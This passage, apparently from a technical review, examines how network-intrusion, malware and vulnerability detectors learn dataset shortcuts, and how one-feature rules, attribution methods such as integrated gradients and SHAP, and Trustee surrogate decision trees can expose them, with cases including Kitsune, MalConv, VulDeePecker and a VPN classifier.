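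Duplicate flows can also make a dataset easy to solve. In *When Simple Model Just Works*, Jerabek, Luxemburk and colleagues (2025) tested a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each new flow the label of the most similar training flow. The classifier used only the sizes, timing and directions of the first few packets. It came within 0.09 percentage points of the best published result on CIC-IDS-2017 and reached 98.3% on UNSW-NB15, where the best published result was 98.9%. Removing duplicates would shrink six of the 12 traffic datasets they examined to less than half their size, and a random split puts copies of the same flow in both the training and test sets.

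Jerabek and colleagues point out that real traffic is repetitive too, because programs send the same requests repeatedly. Duplicates in a dataset are therefore not always a collection error. An auditor can score the classifier separately on test flows that have no copy in the training set. If the classifier does well only on flows that do have a copy, the overall score mostly measures memorization.

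A dataset can still contain shortcuts when the one-feature check finds none. OneR did no better than guessing on CTU-13, a botnet dataset, after D'hooge and colleagues had removed the addresses, ports and times. In their earlier test, the destination port alone had given about 71% accuracy on that dataset, so a detector trained on the original columns could still have used a shortcut. Artifacts can also predict the class in combination. Suppose attacks come from Linux machines in the morning and Windows machines in the afternoon, while benign traffic does the reverse. The operating system and time of day together determine the class, though neither predicts it alone.

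### Kitsune and the packet counter

Even if a simple rule performs as well as a complex detector, the detector may use different information. Kitsune, a neural intrusion detector for small devices, illustrates what further evidence can add.

Kitsune learns what normal traffic looks like and flags traffic that differs. It computes 115 statistics for each packet and passes them to 12 autoencoders, networks trained to reproduce their input. A final autoencoder combines their results. When the networks reproduce a packet's statistics badly, Kitsune gives the packet a high anomaly score.

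One of its test recordings covers 119 minutes on a Wi-Fi network with three PCs and nine internet-connected devices, during which the Mirai botnet malware infects the network. Arp and colleagues plotted the number of packets over time and saw a large jump at 74 minutes, when the attack began. All benign activity also seemed to stop at that moment, although the devices were still there. They suspected that someone had merged separate recordings. Another possible explanation is that the labels mark every packet after the start of the attack as malicious.

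They then replaced Kitsune with a rule from introductory statistics. The rule counts packets in a sliding ten-second window. It computes the lower and upper quartiles of those counts in clean traffic (Q1 and Q3) and the distance between them (IQR). It flags packets whenever the count is below Q1 − 1.5 × IQR or above Q3 + 1.5 × IQR.

| | Kitsune | Packet-count rule |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.968 | 0.998 |
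| Recall at a false-positive rate of 0.001 | 0.882 | 0.996 |
| Recall with no false positives | 0.873 | 0.996 |

Arp and colleagues argue that this recording cannot justify a complicated detector, since a rule using one count per window does better. They do not claim that the rule would catch Mirai on a real network, where the attack would probably be a tiny share of the traffic, or that Kitsune fails on other attacks.

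Researchers later trained a small decision tree to reproduce Kitsune's anomaly scores, and a version with only three branches matched them closely (an R² of 0.94, where 1 is a perfect match). The tree relied on packet counts for each sending device over two periods, one of roughly a minute and the other of roughly a second and a half. To check that Kitsune depended on these counts, the researchers slowed the infected devices' flood of ARP requests, the messages a machine uses to find others on its local network. Kitsune's scores for the attack then fell into the range of benign traffic.

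That is good evidence that Kitsune depended on volume, though the edit also produced some unusually high scores for benign packets, so it changed more than the attack. Volume is a fair signal for a detector meant to find floods. But a detector presented as recognising Mirai infections should also notice one that spreads while generating little traffic, and this recording contains no such examples to test it on.

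### Searching encrypted traffic for suspects

Raw packets contain hundreds of fields, too many for a person to consider one by one, so BiasSeeker, the tool from *Bias in the Shadows* (January 2026), ranks them automatically. It first extracts every field, converts it to a number and discards constant or trivial fields. The paper's 19 datasets cover three tasks: classifying traffic sent through virtual private networks (VPNs), recognising malware traffic and identifying apps.

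The ranking uses adjusted mutual information. Ordinary mutual information favours fields with many values. If every packet has a unique number, that number identifies the packet and hence its label, even if the numbering is random. The adjustment subtracts E, the mutual information expected if the labels were shuffled:

AMI = (I − E) / (max(H(field), H(label)) − E)

Here I is the mutual information and H is entropy, a measure of how varied the values are. For a field with a unique value in every row, I equals E and the score is 0, so this correction can hide a shortcut. If a dataset's makers numbered all the benign rows first and the attacks afterwards, the row number would be a perfect shortcut, but it would score 0 unless someone grouped the numbers into ranges. A threshold rule would find it immediately, so it is worth running both checks.

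People then sort the top fields into three groups. The first group reveals the label because of how the data was collected, and includes addresses, ports and the server name a client sends when opening an encrypted connection. The second includes TCP timestamps and sequence numbers, whose absolute values identify a machine or session, although the differences between packets are meaningful. The third reflects network conditions and includes TTL, checksums and window size.

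Addresses and ports ranked near the top in all three tasks. *Beyond Measurement Metrics* (2026) suggests why for one of the 19 datasets, ISCX VPN-nonVPN, where on average 87% of flow identifiers, which combine ports and protocol, belong to a single application. In malware traffic, raw timestamps were strongly associated with the label, but much less so once the researchers converted them to relative times. Window size was sensitive to network conditions. When the same apps ran on a fast, stable network and on a slow, unreliable one, its distribution changed far more than that of packet length (a divergence of 2.36 against 0.06, where 0 means no change).

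The researchers also measured how the accuracy of NetMamba, a large pre-trained network, and an ordinary decision tree changed when they blanked or randomised suspected fields in six datasets. Hiding addresses and ports lowered both models' accuracy on all six. Blanking them lowered NetMamba's accuracy by between 1.4 and 10.3 percentage points, with the largest drop on a ransomware dataset where its accuracy had been only 39%.

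Blanking the server names raised NetMamba's accuracy on three of the six datasets, so the paper's figures do not support its claim that removing them also caused consistent drops. On one malware dataset, both models stayed above 96% whichever group of fields the researchers hid. That could mean the models detect real behaviour, or that hiding one artifact leaves others that work just as well.

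## Reading attributions for individual predictions

A one-feature rule can reveal a shortcut in the data, but it can't show whether a particular detector uses it. Attribution methods examine the detector itself. For a given file, they score each input feature by its effect on the detector's output, with a positive score if the feature pushed the output towards "malicious" and a negative score if it pushed towards "benign". If the largest scores fall on padding bytes or an app store's address, the detector may be relying on a shortcut.

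### Integrated gradients

The simplest attribution score is the gradient, the rate at which the output changes when one input changes slightly. Gradients mislead when the output has levelled off. If a detector is already certain that a file is malicious, a small change to any feature barely moves the output, so every score is close to zero. Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan proposed in 2017, avoids this by starting from a baseline, an input that stands for the absence of information. The method moves in a straight line from the baseline to the real input and accumulates the gradients on the way:

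IG_i(x) = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂x_i dα

Here f is the detector's output, x is the input, x′ is the baseline and α is the fraction of the distance covered. In practice, programs approximate the integral with an average over evenly spaced points. The feature scores add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness.

Suppose a toy detector has two inputs between 0 and 1, a header value h and a measure of suspicious code c, and its output is 0.2h + 0.8hc. A malicious file has h = 1 and c = 1, so its output is 1. The baseline has h = 0 and c = 0, so its output is 0. Along the straight line from the baseline to the file, both inputs equal α. The gradient for h is 0.2 + 0.8c, which averages 0.6, and the gradient for c is 0.8h, which averages 0.4. These two scores add up to 1, as they should, because that is the difference between the two outputs. With only four points (α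 = 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1), the scores would be 0.7 and 0.5. Their sum of 1.2 is too high, so the auditor should use more points. With fifty points, the sum is 1.016.

Suppose that h is 1 in every real program because Windows requires it. The header value then can't separate malware from benign files, but it still gets the higher score because the baseline lacks it. If the auditor instead uses a benign program with h = 1 and c = 0 as the baseline, h scores 0 and c scores 0.8. The scores explain why the output differs from the output on the baseline, which is an empty input in the first case and a benign program in the second. Someone looking for shortcuts usually wants the comparison with a benign program.

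*Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security* (Warnecke, Arp and colleagues, 2019) gives an example from a detector of malicious PDF files. Integrated gradients ranked a feature for the average position of pages among the most important, although it was present in every benign and every malicious document. A feature with the same value in every file cannot be a shortcut, even if its attribution score is high.

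### Four other methods

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with a neural network's output and works backwards to the inputs. At each layer, it divides the relevance among the units that contributed, keeping the total constant. Like integrated gradients, LRP requires access to the network's internals.

LIME, SHAP and LEMNA need only the detector's outputs. LIME makes copies of a file with random features switched off, records how the output changes, and fits a linear model that gives the most weight to the copies most like the original. The model's coefficients are the features' scores. SHAP uses a rule from game theory for sharing a payout among players. A feature's score is the average change in output when it joins a group of other features, across all possible groups. A common version estimates this average by sampling, much as LIME does but with different weights. LEMNA, designed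 for security, fits a mixture of several linear models and favours similar scores for neighbouring inputs.

### What byte-level detectors look at

Researchers have been particularly interested in attribution for detectors that read a Windows program's raw bytes, because nobody chose the features these detectors use. Windows uses only two fields in the DOS header, the letters "MZ" and the position of the real headers (the COFF header and the "optional" header). The compiled code is usually in a section called .text. Compilers round sections up to a fixed size, which leaves padding between them called slack bytes. Anybody can append data after the last section, in a region called the overlay.

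*Explaining Vulnerabilities of Deep Learning to Adversarial Malware Binaries* (Demetrio, Biggio and colleagues, 2019) applied integrated gradients to MalConv. Bytes are categories (byte 200 is not twice byte 100), so MalConv turns each one into eight learned numbers. The researchers scored each number and averaged the eight scores to get one per byte. They considered two baselines, a file full of zeros and an empty file, which MalConv represents with a special padding symbol. They chose the empty file because MalConv had no response to it, whereas the file of zeros got a 20% chance of being malware.

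Demetrio and colleagues concluded that MalConv had learned spurious correlations in the file headers. For the malware sample they plotted, MalConv gave weight to DOS header bytes that Windows ignores, some towards "malicious" and some towards "benign". The COFF and optional headers together outweighed the code. But they also observed that most of the DOS header is the same in every Windows program. As with h in the toy example, some of the DOS header's score may only reflect the difference between a program and an empty file.

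In *Activation Analysis of a Byte-Based Deep Neural Network for Malware Classification*, Coull and Gardner (2019) were more positive about a deeper network, which they trained on up to 15.6 million files. They used GradientSHAP to explain its output on six files from the NotPetya, WannaCry and BadRabbit ransomware. This method replaces the single baseline with real files drawn at random from a set of 4,000, so bytes common to all programs should receive little credit. They also looked up what each high-scoring run of bytes meant.

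In the network Coull and Gardner studied, evidence that a program was malicious included a checksum of zero, the absence of the directory that signed programs have, and the names of certain imported functions. A zero checksum is harmless, but much malware has an incorrect checksum. Instruction sequences activated filters in the network's first layer but were not among the important features for its final output. Coull and Gardner conclude that a deep enough network with enough data learns features like those that experts design.

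The two studies may disagree less than they appear to. The checksum and the pointer to the signature directory are both in the optional header, one of the regions that outweighed the code in MalConv. Demetrio and colleagues added up scores by region, which shows which regions influenced the network's output but not what it used within them. Even a feature that resembles an expert's isn't necessarily safe to rely on. A checksum depends on how somebody built the file, and a malware author can correct it without touching the malicious code.

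### How much relevance goes to compiler padding

Perasso and colleagues measured how much two byte-level networks, MalConv and BBDNN, rely on regions that should not matter. Both networks had already been trained on EMBER, an older and widely used collection of Windows files. The study used 210 malicious files (30 each of backdoors, coin miners, droppers, keyloggers, ransomware, remote-access tools and trojans) and 210 benign files from the system folder of a fresh Windows 11 installation.

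For each file, the researchers computed integrated gradients at 50 points on the line between an empty-file baseline and the file. They squared the scores, summed the squares within each region, divided each sum by the file's total, and averaged these shares over the files. Much malware renames or removes the .text section, so they treated the first section marked executable as the code. The last column below is what remains after subtracting their figures from 100%.

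| Network and files | DOS header | Slack bytes | Code | Overlay | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MalConv, benign | 4.9% | 25.7% | 53.9% | 0% | 15.5% |
| MalConv, malware | 7.1% | 9.1% | 51.1% | 0% | 32.7% |
| BBDNN, benign | 2.3% | 40.8% | 48.0% | 0% | 8.9% |
| BBDNN, malware | 2.7% | 11.2% | 55.3% | 0% | 30.8% |

Code has the largest share of the relevance in every row, but slack bytes account for 26% on benign files in MalConv and 41% in BBDNN, compared with 9% and 11% on malware. Perasso and colleagues summarise each network by subtracting the shares of the DOS header, slack and overlay from the share of the code. The difference is 0.29 for MalConv and 0.25 for BBDNN, and a negative difference would mean that the irrelevant regions outweigh the code. On benign files alone, the difference for BBDNN is only about 0.05.

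The gap between benign files and malware is hard to interpret because all the benign files came from one Windows installation. These files may share compiler settings and a typical amount of padding that other companies' software lacks. Detectors can learn to recognise Microsoft's products, as they do from the string "Microsoft Corporation". A test on benign programs from many companies would show whether the slack bytes matter for benign software in general.

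Another problem is that longer regions contribute more to the relevance totals, as Perasso and colleagues acknowledge. If every byte in BBDNN's 100-kilobyte window had the same score, padding that filled 41% of the window would receive 41% of the relevance. It would be better to divide each region's share of relevance by its share of the bytes. A result above 1 would then mean that the region received more relevance than its size would predict.

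The choice of baseline matters even more here. Slack bytes are usually zeros. The formula multiplies a feature's score by its difference from the baseline, so an all-zero baseline file would give every zero byte a score of exactly 0. Most of the padding's relevance would disappear, even though the network would be the same. There was a good reason to prefer the empty file as the baseline, but the 26% and 41% are only meaningful relative to it.

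The zeros for the overlay are also weak evidence. Of the 420 files, 283 were longer than BBDNN's window and 100 were longer than MalConv's, so the networks never received the ends of those files, where any overlay would be. The other 320 files fit in MalConv's window, so either they had almost no overlay or the measurement missed it.

For MalConv, code can rank first here even though headers ranked first in the earlier study, because the scores here are squared. Demetrio and colleagues added positive and negative scores, which partly cancel over a long stretch of code, while squares never cancel. Squaring the scores also removes their signs, so the table can't show whether padding pushed a file towards "benign" or "malicious". *Bytes to Threats* (2026) describes the increasing use of transformers, the architecture behind language models, in newer byte-level detectors. Their shares could be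 quite different from those of these two convolutional networks.

### Brackets and placeholders in VulDeePecker

One of the best-known cases in security is VulDeePecker, a neural network that looks for vulnerabilities in C and C++ source code rather than malware or intrusions. Arp and colleagues examined it on 39,757 code snippets, 10,444 of them labelled "vulnerable". The vulnerabilities involved buffers, areas of memory that a program can overrun if it writes too much data.

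They first sorted a sample of snippets by hand and noticed that some buffer sizes seemed to occur in only one class. They then counted the buffers and found that 115 of the 116 with size 32, and 96 of the 100 with size 1,024, were in snippets without a vulnerability.

Arp and colleagues trained VulDeePecker and used LRP to find the ten most relevant tokens (words, numbers or symbols) in each training snippet. The placeholder INT1, which stands for a number, often a buffer size, was in the top ten for 70.8% of snippets, and an opening bracket was for 61.1%. Commas and closing square brackets also ranked highly, although they occur throughout both classes. They concluded that VulDeePecker relies on combinations of artifacts.

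The token ranking is weaker evidence than it appears. VulDeePecker's preprocessing replaces each number with a placeholder such as INT1, so the network cannot distinguish a buffer of size 32 from one of size 100, and cannot have learned the imbalance in sizes from that token. Common tokens can also reach the top ten by chance. Arp and colleagues' example snippet has 41 tokens after preprocessing, four of them opening brackets. Ten tokens chosen from it at random would include at least one opening bracket 69% of the time.

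A comparison with a simpler model is more convincing. Arp and colleagues trained a linear classifier on runs of up to three tokens, with no other information about token order. At a false-positive rate of 2.9%, it found 96.3% of the vulnerable snippets, while VulDeePecker found 81.8% with 18 times as many parameters. (Their AUROC scores, 0.986 and 0.984, don't show this difference.) VulDeePecker therefore probably gains little from processing code as a sequence, which was the reason for using that kind of network.

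The preprocessing also casts doubt on the task, because it cuts each snippet to 50 tokens and hides the numbers, which can make it impossible to tell whether the data fits in the buffer. A high score on such snippets must come from something other than evidence for the right answer.

### How far the methods agree

Warnecke and colleagues compared six attribution methods on VulDeePecker, the PDF detector and two Android detectors. In one test, they removed the highest-ranked features from each sample and measured how fast the detector's confidence in its original answer fell. A steep fall means the method found features the detector relied on. Integrated gradients and LRP did best overall, followed by LIME, then plain gradients and LEMNA, and finally SHAP.

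They also ran each method several times on the same samples. Integrated gradients and LRP gave identical results each time because they involve no random sampling. For LIME, SHAP and LEMNA, fewer than half of the top features were the same from one run to the next. On a detector that reads Android bytecode, with up to about half a million inputs per app, the overlap was 4% or less.

These three methods have particular trouble with benign files. They remove features and measure how the detector's answer changes, but a benign app is usually still classified as benign whichever features are removed. For one Android detector, only 31% of benign apps had at least 5% of their altered copies classified as malicious. For the rest, the explanation may give every feature a score of zero. This is a serious gap in a search for shortcuts, because an artifact such as the address play.google.com can be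 evidence for "benign".

*Can We Trust Your Explanations?* (Fan, Wei and colleagues, 2020) tested LIME, SHAP, LEMNA and two methods that produce rules, Anchor and LORE, on Android malware. The average overlap between the methods' top features was below 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. For one app, LIME counted permission to read text messages as evidence of malware, while SHAP counted it as evidence against. For another app, LORE's rule required the absence of a function that sends text messages when the random forest had 99 trees, but required its presence when the forest had 100.

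LIME and SHAP were fairly stable in these experiments, with an overlap of about 0.85 between nearly identical forests. Fan and colleagues used 295 features, far fewer than most of the detectors that Warnecke and colleagues studied. But Warnecke and colleagues found an overlap below 0.5 even for their PDF detector, which has only 135 features, so the number of features can't fully account for the difference. The type of model and the sampling settings also differed. An auditor should therefore repeat the explanation on the detector being audited instead of relying on a method's reputation.

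Some studies judge explanations by whether they match known malicious behaviour. *Feature Attribution in 5G Intrusion Detection* (2025) finds SHAP less stable than a logic-based method called VoTE-XAI and faults it for missing features that matter to the attacks. Matching known behaviour is a poor criterion for finding shortcuts. If a detector ignores the attack and relies on an artifact, an accurate explanation will point to the artifact and so disagree with what experts know about the attack.

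### Credit for features the detector never uses

SHAP has to estimate the detector's output when only some features are known, and it has two main ways to fill in the rest. Interventional SHAP takes the missing values from other files, which can create combinations that no real program has. Conditional SHAP uses only values that are likely given the known ones. *Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?* (Mohseni, Raff and Gaur, 2026) proves that the conditional version can credit a feature the detector doesn't use.

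In the simplest case, the detector uses feature B and ignores feature R. The score of R is half the difference between the detector's average output on files that share this file's value of R and its average output on all files. Suppose a detector outputs 1 for packed (compressed) programs and 0 for others, and half of the files in a dataset are packed. If 90% of the files with a certain date are packed, the date's score is ½ × (0.9 − 0.5) = +0.2. In a dataset where only 10% of them are packed, the score is −0.2. An auditor could wrongly conclude from either score that the detector uses the date as a shortcut.

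A list of the highest-scoring features can also miss a shortcut. If several features carry exactly the same information, conditional SHAP divides the credit equally among them, even if the detector uses only one. A build tool that leaves traces in ten features could therefore strongly affect the detector while each trace scores too low to reach the top ten. Adding up the scores of related features, as Perasso and colleagues did by region, reduces this risk.

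Mohseni and colleagues tested the division of credit on EMBER data by adding exact copies of features. When they added one copy each of 20 features, the originals lost 49.5% of their credit in one type of tree-based detector, close to the predicted half, while accuracy stayed the same. In another type, the loss varied widely between groups of features. The paper describes the detectors as fixed, but it also discusses how the tree-building process selected between originals and copies, which implies retraining. Some of the copies' credit may therefore reflect actual use by the detectors. The experiment is good evidence that redundancy spreads credit across features, but the claim about unused features depends on the proof.

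### From a score to a reason

Even an accurate score shows only that a feature affected the output. People have to infer the reason, and it is easy to find one that sounds right. In the ransomware files Coull and Gardner examined, some of the strongest evidence for "benign" was in the Rich header, whose contents are encrypted and should look random to the network. Coull and Gardner believe that the network detects the header from the text that follows it, and thereby recognises Microsoft's linker, which much malware does not use. This is plausible, but the scores would look the same if the network had used that text for another reason.

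Warnecke and colleagues warn of the same temptation with VulDeePecker. In one snippet, the highlighted tokens INT0 and INT1 stand in for buffer sizes of 50 and 100 characters, and the network had no access to either number. A programmer reading the highlighted code would still naturally conclude that the network had compared the two sizes.

Attribution can also provide evidence that a detector has learned a real feature of malware. For the Android bytecode detector, integrated gradients and LRP highlighted the same instructions in every sample of the GoldDream malware family. The researchers traced these instructions to the code that intercepts text messages and calls. This consistency and the link to a specific malicious function make the explanation stronger than a highlighted bracket.

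An auditor can make such findings more reliable by using a typical benign file as an additional baseline and checking how often each high-scoring feature occurs in each class. A feature that is equally common in both can't be a shortcut on its own. The auditor can also write down the suspected reason as a testable prediction. For example, if a network relies on traces of Microsoft's linker to label programs benign, removing the Rich header from a benign program should raise its malware score.

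An auditor who explains files one at a time must also guess the detector's general rule from many separate lists of scores. *Beyond the Wrapper* (2026), a study of Windows malware detectors, notes that these scores can vary with the sampling, small changes to the input and the model's random starting point. It instead summarises the whole detector as a decision tree.

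## Copying the detector with a small decision tree

A decision tree classifies a sample through a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether a file is smaller than 50 kilobytes. Each path from the first test to a final label is a rule that a person can read. An auditor can train a tree to reproduce a detector's outputs, which makes it a surrogate for the detector, and then look for artifacts in the tree's rules.

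The tree's main advantage over attributions is that it covers more of the detector's behavior, since twenty explained files might all come from one malware family. It also shows thresholds and combinations of features, which a list of attribution scores leaves out.

### How Trustee builds the tree

Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues (2022), in *AI/ML for Network Security*, introduced a tool called Trustee, which works with any model that returns a prediction. The three-branch copy of Kitsune came from this tool. Some earlier methods limited the size of the tree from the start, which often made it a poor copy, and others worked only with particular kinds of model. Trustee first grows a large, accurate tree and then cuts it down:

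1. Run the detector on its training samples and record its outputs, which replace the true labels.
2. Draw a random share of these samples and split them into a training part and a test part.
3. Fit a decision tree to the training part.
4. Find the test samples on which the tree and the detector disagree, and add copies of them to the pool for the next draw.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times and keep the tree with the highest fidelity.
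6. Prune that tree to its k largest branches.
7. Repeat steps 2 to 6 several times and keep the tree that agrees most often with the others.

Jacobs and colleagues suggest starting with a 30% sample, 50 inner rounds (step 5), 10 outer rounds (step 7) and k = 10. With these settings, Trustee trains 500 trees to produce the final one.

The copies in step 4 make later draws more likely to include the cases the tree got wrong. For the most complex model tested, this step made the tree about 20% smaller and raised its fidelity by two or three percent. It made no difference for models that a small tree could already copy.

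Fidelity is the F1 score of the tree's outputs, with the detector's outputs used as the true labels. Suppose a detector flags 100 of 1,000 files, and the tree also flags 100, of which 95 are the same. Precision and recall are both 95%, so the fidelity is 0.95. It would still be 0.95 if only 60 of the detector's 100 files were malware, because a tree that copies the detector well also reproduces its mistakes. For detectors that output a number, such as Kitsune with its anomaly score, Trustee uses R² instead. Samples duplicated in step 4 can end up on both sides of a later split, so an auditor should measure the final fidelity on samples that Trustee has not used.

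Pruning keeps the branches that classify the most samples. This can remove every branch for a rare attack, since the largest branches may all describe benign traffic. Jacobs and colleagues therefore balanced the classes before copying a random forest trained on CIC-IDS-2017, where one attack had only three flows in the test set.

### The VPN classifier

Their clearest example comes from a related task, telling VPN traffic from other traffic. In 2017, Wang and colleagues published a neural network that does this from the first 784 bytes of each recorded session. They trained it on the ISCX VPN-nonVPN dataset and reported precision and recall of 99.9% or 100% for both classes. Jacobs and colleagues retrained the network, getting a lower average F1 of 0.955, and copied it with Trustee.

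The tree had only three tests, on bytes 43, 47 and 49 (counting from zero), and needed no pruning. It still gave the same output as the network on every test sample.

The researchers opened the recordings to find out what these bytes meant. Each sample starts with 40 bytes of information about the recording itself. In non-VPN samples, an Ethernet header comes next, with the hardware addresses of the receiving and sending machines. About 90% of the VPN samples have no Ethernet header, so the IP header comes next instead. From byte 40 onwards, the same position therefore holds different information in the two classes.

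| Test in the tree | Meaning without an Ethernet header (most VPN samples) | Meaning with an Ethernet header (all non-VPN samples) |
|---|---|---|
| Byte 49 ≤ 17 | Protocol number | Fourth byte of the sender's hardware address |
| Byte 43 ≤ 1 | Part of the packet's length | Fourth byte of the receiver's hardware address |
| Byte 47 ≤ 251 | Part of the fragment offset | Second byte of the sender's hardware address |

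(The paper's text reverses the two meanings of byte 47. The slides for a talk of the same title by Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues (2023) have them the right way round.)

The tests on bytes 49 and 43 have nothing to do with how a VPN behaves. The test on byte 49 comes first and separates nearly all the samples. The VPN samples have no Ethernet header, so this byte holds the protocol number, which is 6 for TCP and 17 for UDP. In non-VPN samples, the byte is an arbitrary part of a network card's address and is usually higher than 17. Two of the non-VPN machines happened to have the values 13 and 2, and the test on byte 43 corrects those cases.

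Jacobs and colleagues tested whether the network depended on these bytes by changing all three in the VPN samples to imitate non-VPN samples. If the tree had fully captured how the network classified samples, the network would have misclassified every VPN sample. Its scores did not change, so the researchers altered longer stretches of bytes.

| Bytes altered | Average precision | Average recall | Average F1 |
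|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.959 | 0.956 | 0.955 |
| 43, 47 and 49 | 0.959 | 0.956 | 0.955 |
| 32 to 63 | 0.889 | 0.861 | 0.856 |
| 0 to 63 | 0.831 | 0.757 | 0.734 |
| 0 to 127 | 0.753 | 0.555 | 0.398 |

They compare the last result to flipping a coin, but the averages look more like those of a network that gives almost every sample the same label. If that label were right for 55.5% of the samples, always choosing it would give an average recall of 0.555 and an average F1 of 0.40, weighted by class size.

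### Why a perfect copy was not the full explanation

The network could ignore changes to three bytes because many other bytes carried the same information. Byte 23, for instance, holds the recording's link type, which the slides list as 1 for samples with an Ethernet header and 101 for samples without one.

If the network used only byte 23 and the tree used only byte 49, they would still agree on nearly every real recording, because the two bytes almost always indicate the same class. The tree-fitting procedure chooses whichever test best separates the detector's outputs, without access to the detector's internal workings. A surrogate can therefore rely on a feature that the detector ignores, much as conditional SHAP can assign importance to one.

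*Axiomatic Characterisations of Sample-based Explainers* (2024) gives a more general reason for caution. For any classifier and any dataset, there is a decision tree that matches the classifier on every sample in the dataset, though it may have to be huge and memorise the samples. A tree with perfect fidelity on those samples can therefore still disagree with the classifier on other inputs.

The VPN tree was too small to have memorised the samples, and it matched the network on the test data. This is good evidence that three bytes are enough to predict the network's output on traffic from this dataset. A rule with three tests is therefore as accurate here as the neural network, which already undermines the published result. But only the edits could show which bytes the network needed.

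The edits to the first 64 bytes are the most informative, since those bytes mostly describe the recording, the hardware and the packet's routing. The further drop to 0.398 is harder to interpret because bytes 64 to 127 can include the start of the session's content, which might contain legitimate evidence of a VPN protocol. Random bytes also produce samples unlike any real recording, which could confuse even a good classifier.

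### Instability, size and the need for an expert

Trustee uses random samples, so two runs can produce different trees. Jacobs and colleagues ran it 50 times on the CIC-IDS-2017 random forest with the outer loop switched off. The trees mostly agreed, but a few had an average agreement with the others of only about 80%. The outer loop makes an auditor less likely to receive one of these unusual trees.

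However, agreement compares the trees' outputs, not their features. A tree that tests byte 23 and one that tests byte 49 would count as almost identical, even though they suggest different explanations. An auditor should therefore run Trustee several times and compare the features near the top of each tree.

The tree can also be too large to read. The copy of the CIC-IDS-2017 forest had 899 nodes before pruning, and some versions had up to 1,491. Pruning with k = 3 made it small enough to read, but the rules it removed may be the ones that describe how the detector handles unusual cases. This can happen even when overall fidelity is high, because a tree that agreed with a detector on 99.99% of the 2.8 million flows in CIC-IDS-2017 could still disagree on 280, and those could include all 36 infiltration flows in the original dataset.

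Even a short tree takes expertise to interpret. The rule "Byte 49 ≤ 17" looked suspicious only after someone had worked out the file format. Trustee also produces a report listing the features, the number of samples on each branch and the distribution of values, but an expert still has to decide whether a rule makes sense. A very small tree, like a successful one-feature rule, may only mean that the task is easy.

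One confirmed shortcut is enough to show that a detector's score can't be trusted, but a tree with only sensible rules doesn't show that the detector is free of shortcuts. Pruning may have removed the bad rule, or the tree may have used a sensible feature in place of a correlated artifact.

### What the same group did next

Beltiukov, Gupta and colleagues later used Trustee to decide what new data to collect (*In Search of netUnicorn*, 2023). They trained four types of model on traffic from a university network to detect password guessing against a web server, then tested them on traffic from several cloud providers. At first, the F1 scores on the cloud traffic were between 0.56 and 0.66. The trees for all four models tested the TTL at the top, because nearly all the machines producing benign traffic had the same TTL.

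The researchers collected new traffic from a more varied mix of machines, but the F1 scores rose only to between 0.61 and 0.78. The trees now split first on the server's initial window size. For the next round, the researchers made the attack tool open a new connection for each password and added more varied benign traffic. The scores rose to between 0.92 and 0.95, and the leading features were packet sizes and their variation, which plausibly distinguish repeated login attempts. Beltiukov and colleagues say they cannot guarantee that no shortcuts remain.

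They also ran LIME and SHAP on 100 random samples from the first round. Both methods ranked TTL first for every sample, so explaining individual predictions would have raised the same suspicion. The tree's wider coverage matters more when a detector uses different rules for different groups of samples.

*When Something Looks Too Good To Be True, It Usually Is!*, a January 2025 editorial by Willinger, Ferreira and colleagues, summarised the group's work on nine models from eight papers. All nine had published F1 scores close to 1. The group considers a model credible if it would work in new settings and people can understand its decisions. They judged that none of the nine was credible and traced every failure to the training data. They found the papers through an informal survey and included only those whose results they could reproduce, so their results can't be used to estimate how often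 models fail across the field.

Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that developers should use interpretable models from the start instead of explaining opaque ones afterwards. In the editorial, Willinger and colleagues agree with much of this, but reply that networking experts often can't agree on which features to use, so developers need a wider choice of models. The VPN case gives Rudin's argument some support. If a three-test tree can match the network, developers who had first trained a tree on the same bytes would probably have noticed the problem before publication.

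Newer neural networks, pre-trained on large amounts of raw traffic, have similar weaknesses. In *netFound*, Beltiukov, Guo and colleagues (2023) tested three of them on a dataset of mobile-app traffic in which a timestamp field revealed the app. Removing that field lowered one model's score from 99.8 to 32.8, another's from 99.7 to 63.5 and the third's from 97.2 to 87.0. Their own model, netFound, ignores the field by design and scored 65.4 both times, though the third model still scored higher without the field.

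### Trustee on Windows malware

*Beyond the Wrapper* (May 2026) applies Trustee to detectors of Windows malware. Both malware authors and legitimate developers pack programs, which means compressing and sometimes encrypting them. The researchers used six datasets of 8,792 files. Half the files in each dataset were packed malware, and the other half were benign files that ranged from entirely unpacked in one dataset to entirely packed in another. For each dataset, the researchers trained a neural network called TabNet as the detector and ran Trustee five times on samples that overlapped as little as possible.

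When all the benign files were unpacked, the string "QQSV" was the most important feature in four of the five runs. It appeared in 3,018 of the 4,396 benign files and in fewer than 400 of the malicious ones. The letters are the bytes of four common compiler-generated processor instructions displayed as text, and packing usually hides them.

Once a fifth of the benign files were packed, bytes from digital signatures became prominent instead, and they remained so even when every file was packed. In one run where only some benign files were packed, a signature pattern appeared in 63% of the benign files and 4% of the malware. Packing had become a less reliable sign of malware, so the detector apparently learned another artifact.

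The paper concludes that 85–90% of the important features did not reflect malicious behaviour. That figure depends on how the researchers and the experts they consulted classified each feature. They counted instruction sequences as behaviour, although "QQSV" shows that these can also be compiler artifacts.

The study reports the same pattern for XGBoost, an ensemble of decision trees. But for the dataset with only unpacked benign files, the top five features are the same as TabNet's, and their importance scores match to three decimal places. This looks like a copying error, so that part of the comparison doesn't independently confirm the pattern. The two models' results differ for the other mixes.

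On EMBER, a single feature dominated the tree in each run, but the feature changed from run to run. In one run, it was whether a program imports GetDC, a function for drawing on the screen, which had an importance of 1. The paper takes this as evidence that the detector relies on a single feature at a time. But this import alone seems very unlikely to give the detector its accuracy of more than 95%, and it is more likely that the tree was a poor copy. Importance scores are calculated from the tree, so an auditor can use them to understand the detector only if the tree's fidelity is high.

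### Alternatives to a tree of features

*Bias in the Shadows* criticises Trustee-style diagnosis because the result depends on the particular classifier and explanation tool. It also points out that an interpretable model is not always easier to understand. Its alternative, BiasSeeker, examines only the data, so it cannot replace a surrogate in an audit of a finished model.

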